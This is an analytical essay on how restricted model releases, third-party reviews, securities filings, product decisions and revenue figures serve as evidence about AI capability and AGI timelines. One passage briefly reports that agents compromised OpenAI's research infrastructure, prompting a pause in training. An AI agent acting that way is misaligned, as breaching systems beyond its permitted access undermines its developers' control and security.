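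Unreleased models contributed only a small part of the measured acceleration, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They mattered more as evidence that the faster pace had lasted. The newer internal models make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

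Epoch AI's public scores show a smaller change. Anthropic's monthly gain on the ECI was only about 14 percent higher in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. A 1.9-fold rise in pace in October 2025 would have made it about 60 percent higher, because four of the year's months came before the change. Errors in the scores could explain much of the difference, and Anthropic's models may also do better on the benchmarks the company chose for its own index.

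METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors played a large role in late 2025. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. One researcher, however, told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

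In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already raised doubts about an earlier survey, asking what question Anthropic had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering it.

Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling of the company's pace of progress. Capability improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose compute contributes c to the yearly growth rate and algorithms contribute s. For the total to double while compute's contribution stays at c, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from s to 2s + c. That is 3 times its old rate if c and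 s were equal, and 2.5 times if c was half of s.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress must rise by a factor of 2 to 3, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about 10. This is close to the staff's answer of 12, but the match depends on the square-root assumption. If progress rose with the cube root of labour instead, the required gain would be 8 to 27 times even before that allowance.

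Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves considerable weight because METR saw the data and kept control of its conclusions.

### GPT-2 and the Mythos models

When a developer restricts a model because of a stated danger, the restriction is also evidence about risk. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only the smallest version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

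| | GPT-2 | Mythos models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First access | Everyone for the smallest version, research partners for the full one | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure firms |
| Stated danger | Fake news, impersonation, automated spam and phishing | Finding and exploiting software flaws without human help |
| Outside tests | Four research organisations studied the full model before its release | METR assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research |
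| What followed | Full release after nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse by then | A comparable model with safeguards on general sale in under three months, and new attacks on cryptographic schemes |

The immediate harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not occur. Its concern that machines would write convincing text was reasonable, but its decision to restrict GPT-2 didn't show that the model was dangerous. Nor did the restriction keep the capability scarce for long. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing power.

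The evidence for Mythos is stronger. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affects systems in use. Cryptographers can check both results, which show unusual ability in a field close to the one that had worried Anthropic.

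METR's test is less useful here because it covers a different danger. It evaluated how well Mythos 5.1 does AI research, which can't confirm how well the model breaks into computers. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access to the model for a few tests of its own. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary.

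Restricting a model gives defenders only limited time. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The copy of GPT-2 took six months.

### Why a developer might restrict a model

A real danger is only one possible reason for restricting a model. The company may lack the computing power to serve it, want the publicity or be following a government's demands.

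Scarce computing power could plausibly explain why Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model cost about five times as much as the previous one, which suggests that it was much larger. But scarcity doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 in June but not Fable 5, since they have the same underlying model and price and differ only in their safeguards.

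Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a share offering on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe, and a restricted release can serve both aims.

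The restriction is more credible if it costs the company money. OpenAI sold no language models in 2019, so holding back GPT-2 cost it no sales. A developer that withholds a frontier model in 2026 gives up revenue during the months when the model is most profitable. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because the developer can use the computing power for other work. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week across the workloads it analysed. Other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

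The timing of those measures makes publicity an unlikely motive. OpenAI imposed them on 7 August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It didn't announce until 1 September that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. A precaution that slows a company's own researchers weeks before the public hears of it is better evidence of real concern than a warning at a launch.

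Governments can also restrict access to models. In June 2026 Dean Ball criticised US restrictions on who could use new frontier models. Willison quotes his objection that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". If officials choose the customers, the restriction reflects the government's view of the risk, which the developer may not share.

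The Five Eyes intelligence partners warned in June that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems could be months away. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that the statement named no AI company, but industry discussion had focused on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials may have secret evidence, or they may be reacting to the same announcements as everyone else. A forecaster who treats Anthropic's restriction and the official warning as independent signals may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

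### Statements under liability or outside scrutiny

Companies sometimes disclose information about private capabilities that prices and launches would not reveal. These disclosures are more reliable when someone can punish or contradict a false one. Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its research show how much such checks can matter.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, reaching it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more computing power.

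Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. But METR read a private version that, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey provided little evidence about risk.

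In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

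Companies and their directors can be liable for misleading investors in an S-1, so this statement deserves more weight than a launch announcement. But liability mainly discourages companies from leaving out risks, and a company can guard against it by saying only that something "may" happen. Investors might also welcome the news that research is speeding up, so the admission wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interest. It is persuasive because METR, which was not selling shares, had reached a similar conclusion from internal data.

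The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, concerns findings that outsiders can't examine. The companies had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had discovered, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Government agencies know about the discoveries and could contradict a false account, although the statement isn't a securities filing. The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, separate from Anthropic's published work on lattices. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the findings exist, but can't tell how serious they are.

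### Whether a company would stop selling its best AI

One argument is that a company with transformative AI, able to do most skilled work, would stop selling it and use it itself. Computing power that serves customers can't also do the company's own work, so selling access becomes wasteful once that work is worth more than the sales. On this view, since companies still sell their best models, none of them has transformative AI.

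If companies were moving in this direction, they would keep their best models private for longer, tighten customers' limits and devote more computing power to their own research. So far, there is much evidence only for the last of these. OpenAI's internal use of agents was doubling roughly every month, while Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on computing power triples each year. If agents used 1 percent of that power (an invented figure) and both trends continued, they would use half of it in six or seven months. Other evidence points the other way, since Astra went on general sale and Anthropic lowered the price of its Fable models in November.

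Strong commercial pressures also push companies to keep selling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a company without sales would have to raise all of that money from investors. If a company withdrew its best model, customers could move to a rival whose model was only a few months behind. Using AI internally also has diminishing returns, since the first agent probably helps a researcher more than the hundredth. A company would therefore probably keep dividing its computing power between customers and research long after internal use became extremely valuable.

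A developer could also withhold its strongest model and sell a smaller one trained on its output, and customers might not notice. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warns that if developers don't release very powerful AI quickly, public evidence about it could arrive late.

These pressures make continued sales much weaker evidence than a halt would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company close to transformative AI would keep selling its best model with probability 0.8, and any other company with probability 0.98. Continued sales then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.98, or about 0.8, which only slightly lowers the odds that the company is close. A halt has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.02, which multiplies those odds by 10.

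Even a halt in sales could have another cause, such as a government order or a security failure. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. If such events raise the probability that an ordinary company stops selling from 0.02 to 0.1, the ratio for a halt falls from 10 to 2.

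## What the choice of products shows about a company's expectations

No leading developer has stopped selling its best models, so observers also look for clues in the companies' other products. In late 2025 and early 2026, several argued that OpenAI and its rivals were making products that no company would bother with if it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

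### Sora and erotica

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos from text descriptions, with an app that showed people a feed of each other's videos. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, argued in October that OpenAI's decision to release the app mattered more than whether it lasted. Newport also cited Altman's remark that ChatGPT might soon offer "erotica" to adults. The argument has five steps, though Newport leaves the fourth unstated:

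1. A company that expected its AI to run large parts of the economy soon wouldn't bother with a video feed or erotica.
2. OpenAI launched the first and considered the second.
3. So OpenAI no longer expects its AI to do that.
4. OpenAI knows better than outsiders what its technology can do.
5. So the technology is probably not that powerful.

The first step is the weakest, because a company can make a video app and still pursue better models. The app slows that work only if it takes computing power, staff or attention that research needs. Suppose a research project would take 36 months with all of a company's computing power, and a product uses 2 percent of that power. If progress is proportional to computing power, the project takes about three weeks longer. If the product also earns enough to buy 5 percent more computing power, the project finishes about a month early.

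Altman made similar points in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said that Sora would get only a small share of OpenAI's computing power and that research almost always had priority for chips. He also thought that models of how the physical world behaves would matter more for AGI than people expected. In a reply to critics quoted by the Ukrainian news site Mezha, he said that OpenAI needed capital and hoped to "make some money" from such products. He added that people had questioned ChatGPT in the same way in 2022.

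Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power Sora used. *Why Sora failed*, by the investor research firm Sacra, estimates that generating videos cost $15 million a day, or about $5.4 billion a year. *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI burned roughly $8 billion in cash in 2025, so Sora's cost would equal two thirds of that. At Sacra's cost of $1.30 a clip, $15 million a day implies 11.5 million clips, more than two a day for each of the app's roughly five million monthly users. The estimate is therefore probably too high, or describes only the busiest weeks. But if the true cost was even half the estimate, Sora was a larger sacrifice than Altman suggested, and Newport's first step is stronger than it looks.

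Sora is also a poor example of products paying for research, because the app lost money. A better reply to Newport is that a company may hedge against its own forecast. Even if OpenAI's leaders were 80 percent sure of transformative AI within five years, they would still see a 20 percent chance of having to depend on ordinary products for revenue. Trying to build a rival to TikTok is consistent with that level of confidence.

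### Paying to teach office skills

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, made a related argument based on how companies train their models. AI developers pay other firms to build practice environments where a model learns tasks by trial and error, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, because they can learn on the job.

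Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks, and building a training programme for each task in each lab would never be worthwhile.

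His argument about expectations goes as follows:

1. If developers expected models to learn on the job soon, they wouldn't pay to teach them each skill in advance.
2. They do pay for this.
3. So they don't expect models to learn on the job soon.
4. Without that ability, AGI is not close.

The first step leaves out how quickly the training might pay for itself. Suppose a set of practice environments costs $1 million, and the improved model earns an extra $250,000 a month. The developer recovers its money in four months, so the purchase makes sense even if the developer expects models to learn on the job within a year. An outsider could conclude only that the developer doesn't expect models to do so in the next four months.

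Patel considers two other replies. One is that developers need this kind of training to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, but training models to make them may only show that developers want revenue as well as research.

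The other reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. He may be right about most jobs, but his main examples of what developers pay to teach models are browsers and Excel. Those are common tools, so the reply accounts for the spending he set out to explain.

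Developers may also have bought practice environments because training in them improved their models. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, attribute major capability gains in the preceding months to more computing power for reinforcement learning, the method that uses these environments. A company that expected rapid progress would therefore have had good reason to buy them.

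### Advertising as a retreat

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the US on ChatGPT's free and $8 plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents the ads as a way to give more people access with fewer usage limits. But Altman had called ads a last resort in 2024, and Olson took the change as a sign that OpenAI badly needed revenue. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) connects the ads to the loss that OpenAI projected for 2026.

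Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested that a company's decision to sell ads is a sign that it doesn't expect AGI soon. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him about a joke that companies planning to rely on advertising revenue must be nowhere near AGI. Hassabis called such decisions "tells" and asked why those who say AGI is near would "bother with ads".

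A company that expects AGI soon may still have good reason to sell ads. AGI would plausibly earn far more than advertising, but it can't pay any bills before it exists. If a company expects AGI in two years but has money for only one, it needs ads more than a company with no such plans. Selling ads isn't necessarily a retreat either. If OpenAI turned to them as a last resort, that shows its plan was expensive, but not that the plan was failing.

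Ads are a better source of money for research than Sora was, because they need little extra computing power. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though the higher rate may not last. OpenAI projects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so ads are a useful addition even at the lower rate.

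The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought ads could also let OpenAI give its most powerful models to the 90 percent or more of users who don't pay, in the hope that they would use ChatGPT more. Ad revenue so far would pay for little of that use. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year is at most $2 per user. At GPT-6 Sol's list price, that buys 200,000 tokens of output a year, or a few long answers a week.

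A comparison between companies also counts against Hassabis' argument. In January he thought AGI was five to ten years away. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) notes that this was later than his peers at OpenAI and Anthropic suggested. If ads were a sign of modest expectations, Google should have been the first to put them in its chatbot. But Hassabis said Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, while OpenAI went ahead with them.

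Google's position then changed. On an earnings call in April, its business chief, Philipp Schindler, said the company was exploring ads in Gemini, according to Ubergizmo (2026). ARY News' *Google considers adding ads to Gemini app after search AI testing* (2026) adds that he gave no format or date. In June, Stanford GSB (2026) reported Hassabis as saying that the AGI future was just around the corner. He may still have meant several years, but he had hardly become more pessimistic as Google moved towards ads. A simpler explanation for why a company would want ads in a chatbot is the number of people who use it without paying.

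### What happened after Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, six months after launching it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app was using a lot of computing power when every frontier developer was short of it. Demand had also dropped sharply. Sora topped the App Store in October, but its monthly downloads went from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, according to Sacra. Newport was right about the product, as he had doubted that it would last and had named its running costs as a major problem.

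OpenAI closed Sora as part of a wider change. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told staff to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. Axios also mentions lawsuits, complaints about deepfakes and a possible share offering. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI would also wind down a $1 billion deal with Disney. A company that gives up such a deal probably has a better use for its chips, though it may just want to stop losing money.

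Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the Sora research team would keep working on simulating the world, now to advance robotics. This supports Altman's claim that the research had a purpose beyond entertainment, but it also suggests that the research could have been done without the app.

OpenAI's product choices that month gave conflicting evidence about its expectations. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* mentions reports that OpenAI had also paused its plans for erotica. By Newport's logic, dropping both products meant that the company's hopes had risen. But two days after the Sora announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it would extend its ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which by Hassabis' logic meant that its hopes were still low. A shortage of chips and a need for money explain all three decisions without any change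 in what OpenAI expected from its research.

Capability, as measured by the best public ECI score, rose as fast in the ten months after GPT-5's release in August 2025 as it had before. In the a16z interview, Altman had predicted that models would be making important scientific discoveries within two years. An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, less than eight months after Sora's launch. Although Altman had an interest in sounding optimistic, believing him would have led to a better capability forecast than lowering expectations because of Sora.

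One case can't show that product choices never reveal anything. OpenAI's leaders might have had low expectations in October 2025 and been wrong, in which case Newport was right about their expectations but the fourth step of his argument failed. Rising test scores refute the claim, which others made at the time, that OpenAI was making consumer products because progress had stalled, but they don't refute Newport's more cautious conclusion that the technology wasn't powerful enough "to deliver a new world all at once".

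Commercial pressure could also slow progress directly, whatever the company expects. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 essay, predicted that investors would force AI companies to make money within 12 to 18 months, from consumers and ads or from businesses. It also predicted that this would slow progress, because an agent for customer service needs different skills from one that does AI research. The first prediction held up well, since OpenAI pursued both sources of revenue. The second failed, partly because the most successful business product was a coding agent, which AI researchers can use too. A turn towards business customers is therefore weak evidence about the pace of research unless the product is useless to researchers.

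### Whether models can learn on the job

The events of 2026 don't settle Patel's claim about learning on the job. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Higher benchmark scores fit that description, because a developer can raise them by training a model in more skills before its release. The scores don't show whether the model gets better at a job after a month of doing it.

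Researchers disagreed about how hard this problem was. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued that larger systems of the existing kind would eventually do something indistinguishable from human learning. In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet found a way for a model to keep changing itself as it works.

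Some researchers still considered the problem unsolved in October. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* features Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton has an obvious interest in saying that existing models can't do this, but he has also committed his own time to working on that belief.

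Patel expected developers to release something called continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. His forecast for human-level learning can't be proved wrong before the 2030s unless the ability arrives early. A useful test would give an agent the same job for a month, without its developer retraining it, and compare the change in its error rate from the first week to the last with a new employee's. An agent that relies on its own notes should still count as learning if its errors fall as much as a person's would.

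### Ambitious products

Ambitious products may not show that a company has very capable AI, any more than modest products show that it expects little. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, Newport asked *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* (2026). OpenAI had released agents in the meantime, so it would have been premature to treat their launch as proof that Altman was right.

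An agent only has to succeed once for a demonstration, but customers need it to succeed almost every time. If an agent gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time, and one error ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent a step, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. A company can therefore give a convincing demonstration long before its agent is reliable, and it has reason to release the agent early to attract users and find out where the agent fails.

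Some ambitious products are dropped or delayed, and others are more limited than they sound. In the same week that OpenAI announced Sora's closure, it gave up on having ChatGPT handle purchases and went back to helping people browse. The device it is designing with Jony Ive, formerly Apple's chief designer, became public in early 2025 and will not ship before February 2027, according to court filings that Axios cites. Hassabis called Google's Personal Intelligence "baby steps" because it draws on a user's own data without changing the underlying model.

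Sustained use is better evidence of capability than a launch. Sora's first weeks at the top of the App Store reflected curiosity, most of which had gone by February. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because developers kept paying for them and OpenAI reorganised its business around them. But use can lag capability by months while companies change how they work, so an agent with few customers may still be capable.

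### Decisions that would reveal more

A product decision is evidence of what a company expects if it would be sensible under one expectation and a mistake under the other. Sora, ads and training in Excel make sense either way, because they cost little compared with the whole company or pay off quickly. Decisions that tie up money for years, or that lose money if the AI doesn't work, would be better evidence of which expectation the company holds.

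| Decision | If the company expects rapid gains | If it expects slow gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing a five-year contract for hand-built practice environments | Wasteful, because models may soon learn without them | Sensible |
| Hiring thousands of consultants to adapt models to each customer | Mostly wasteful, for the same reason | Sensible |
| Ending a profitable product that uses a lot of computing power | Sensible if research needs the power more | A needless loss |
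| Promising now to charge only for finished work on long jobs from next year | Sensible | Likely to lose money |

Closing Sora isn't an example of the third decision, because the app was unprofitable. The first two decisions are often hard to see from outside. Companies rarely publish the length of their contracts, though job advertisements can reveal a hiring campaign.

Decisions about training can also put a company at a disadvantage. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, until at least January 2027. The delay gives rivals time, so it makes more sense if Anthropic thinks the next model could be dangerous than if it expects an ordinary improvement. But a delay of a few weeks gives rivals little time, and a shortage of chips could also cause one.

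Outsiders would learn most about what agents can do if companies charged only for finished work. If an attempt at a job costs a company $20 in computing power and the customer pays $50 only when the agent succeeds, the company breaks even when 40 percent of attempts succeed. At the October success rates of OpenAI's agents (46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent for four to eight), the company would make $3 per attempt on the shorter jobs and lose $2.50 on the longer ones. The longest job a company is willing to sell on these terms would be a rough public measure of how reliable it thinks its agents are. Outsiders would have to read the contract, though, because a company risks very little by making a promise that excludes difficult jobs.

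## What revenue and spending show

Few customers can yet pay only for finished work, but they all decide every month whether AI is worth its price. Some forecasters therefore trust revenue more than benchmarks. A developer can train a model to score well on a known test but would struggle to keep thousands of businesses paying for a model that doesn't help them. Forecasters can also compare revenue with the size of the world economy, whereas nobody knows which benchmark score would correspond to AGI.

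Revenue also depends on prices, chip supply and how quickly customers change their habits, so it can grow fast even when the models stay the same.

### Revenue growth in 2026

Forecasters most closely watch the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It had roughly tripled in 2024 and grown 4.7-fold in 2025, so growth sped up as the companies got bigger. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

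Anthropic's filings for its share offering are more reliable than leaked run rates. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. An amended filing in November added the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47 percent that quarter to $17 billion, after growing 144 percent in the second quarter. At the third quarter's growth rate, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold a year.

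Growth may also have slowed within the third quarter. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. If that run rate was twelve times July's revenue, the company earned about $5.4 billion in July and an average of $5.8 billion a month in August and September, only 6 percent more. But this estimate is rough, because companies don't always calculate a run rate from a full calendar month.

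OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. In September several news outlets put its run rate near $70 billion, but in October OpenAI told investors it was almost $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the gap to differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic account for sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, and the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

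Restating Anthropic's revenue using OpenAI's method makes less difference. KSL reports that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of its sales through them, and that those sales made up half of its revenue last year. Removing the partners' cut would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent, taking its annualized third-quarter revenue from $68 billion to about $62 billion.

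Accounts differ on where the $70 billion came from. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that the figure was one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. If the run rate was near $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. That fits OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, which is about $27 billion annualized. OpenAI therefore probably grew faster than Anthropic over the summer.

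This kind of accounting difference doesn't affect a growth rate as long as the method and the share of cloud sales stay the same. It matters when comparing two companies, or when joining an old figure to a new one that uses a different method.

### From Anthropic's growth to a date for AGI

Early in 2026 the forecaster Thomas Larsen set out a short argument for expecting AGI soon:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may continue to do so.
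2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. At tenfold growth, Anthropic reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI arrives between those dates.

Larsen counts AI as AGI if AI research would slow more without the AIs than without the humans. The upper limit of $10 trillion is a little less than a tenth of the world economy. Larsen reasons that if one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably account for at least half of the economy. Larsen was more confident in the second premise than in the first, and expected growth to slow at some point.

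The table shows how much the first premise matters. It starts from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, an annual rate of $68 billion, dated to mid-August 2026.

| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold (Larsen's trend) | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.6-fold (third-quarter pace) | November 2026 | May 2028 | November 2029 |
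| 3-fold | December 2026 | January 2029 | early 2031 |
| 2-fold | March 2027 | mid-2030 | late 2033 |

Anthropic will probably reach $100 billion within months at any of these rates, so passing the lower limit would be almost no evidence of AGI. One critic noted that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year. A defender replied that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, while AI companies sell something new. The distinction is fair, but it supports setting the lower limit above $100 billion.

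A single company's growth also combines the growth of its market with customers won from rivals. If their trends continued, Anthropic would earn $10 trillion by the end of 2028 and OpenAI about $800 billion. Well before then, OpenAI could make more money by renting its chips to Anthropic than by using them itself. Their combined revenue is therefore a better basis for extrapolation.

Investors don't seem to have believed in tenfold growth either. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. On Larsen's trend, the company would be earning $1 trillion a year by late 2027. If such a company would be worth at least $10 trillion, an investor who saw even a 30 percent chance of that outcome would value Anthropic at $3 trillion or more, ignoring the time value of money and the risk of government intervention.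 Anthropic also says in its prospectus that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, although companies routinely include such warnings.

### Whether the argument is circular

Another critic compared Larsen's argument to watching a puppy double in size, extrapolating until it is enormous, and concluding that it must be a mutant. Anthropic can't earn $10 trillion by 2028 without AGI, so anyone who predicts that revenue has already assumed AGI will arrive.

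The objection is correct about probability. If $10 trillion in revenue requires AGI, reaching it by 2028 can't be more likely than AGI arriving by 2028. A sceptic who gives AGI a 5 percent chance by then must give the revenue 5 percent or less, and extending the trend line doesn't change that.

Defenders replied that all known dogs stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy. Others said the argument is about how fast AI is improving, as measured by revenue, and only looks circular because it uses the word "AGI".

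Neither reply solves the problem with extrapolating revenue, but the revenue companies have already earned is evidence. Suppose a forecaster in January had given a combined run rate above $100 billion by August a probability of 0.3 if AGI was coming by 2028 and 0.1 if it wasn't. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is 3, so passing $100 billion raises a 5 percent probability of AGI by 2028 to about 14 percent. How far the forecast should move depends on how surprising the growth would have been if AGI wasn't coming by 2028, which the trend line can't show.

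The second premise has a separate weakness, which is that AI not much better than today's might eventually earn trillions if companies spent a decade building it into everything they do. One defender accepted this and narrowed the claim to revenue of $10 trillion by 2029, because industries couldn't reorganise themselves around today's AI that quickly. The narrower claim makes the argument sounder, but even more dependent on growth not slowing.

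### Extrapolating the whole industry

You and Bye apply the same method to OpenAI and Anthropic together. If their revenue triples every year from $105 billion, it matches a world economy of about $115 trillion after

ln(115,000 / 105) / ln 3 = 6.4 years

or early in 2033. They call this extrapolation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. Its use is to show that either growth slows down within about six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

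Even a mild slowdown changes the date a lot. Going from $105 billion to $115 trillion takes just over ten doublings, and at the present rate the first would take about seven and a half months. The table shows what happens if the growth rate then falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling.

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Time to match the world economy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.4 years |
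| 10 percent | about 11 years |
| 20 percent | about 22 years |
| 30 percent | about 53 years |

The 30 percent figure comes from *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), which uses revenue to argue that AGI is further away than most people in the field think. Erdil preferred Nvidia's revenue as the measure because Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, publishes quarterly accounts and sells to the whole industry. The threshold in this argument is the total pay of everyone whose job could be done remotely, which is about $7.4 trillion a year in the US. Multiplying by four for the world gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

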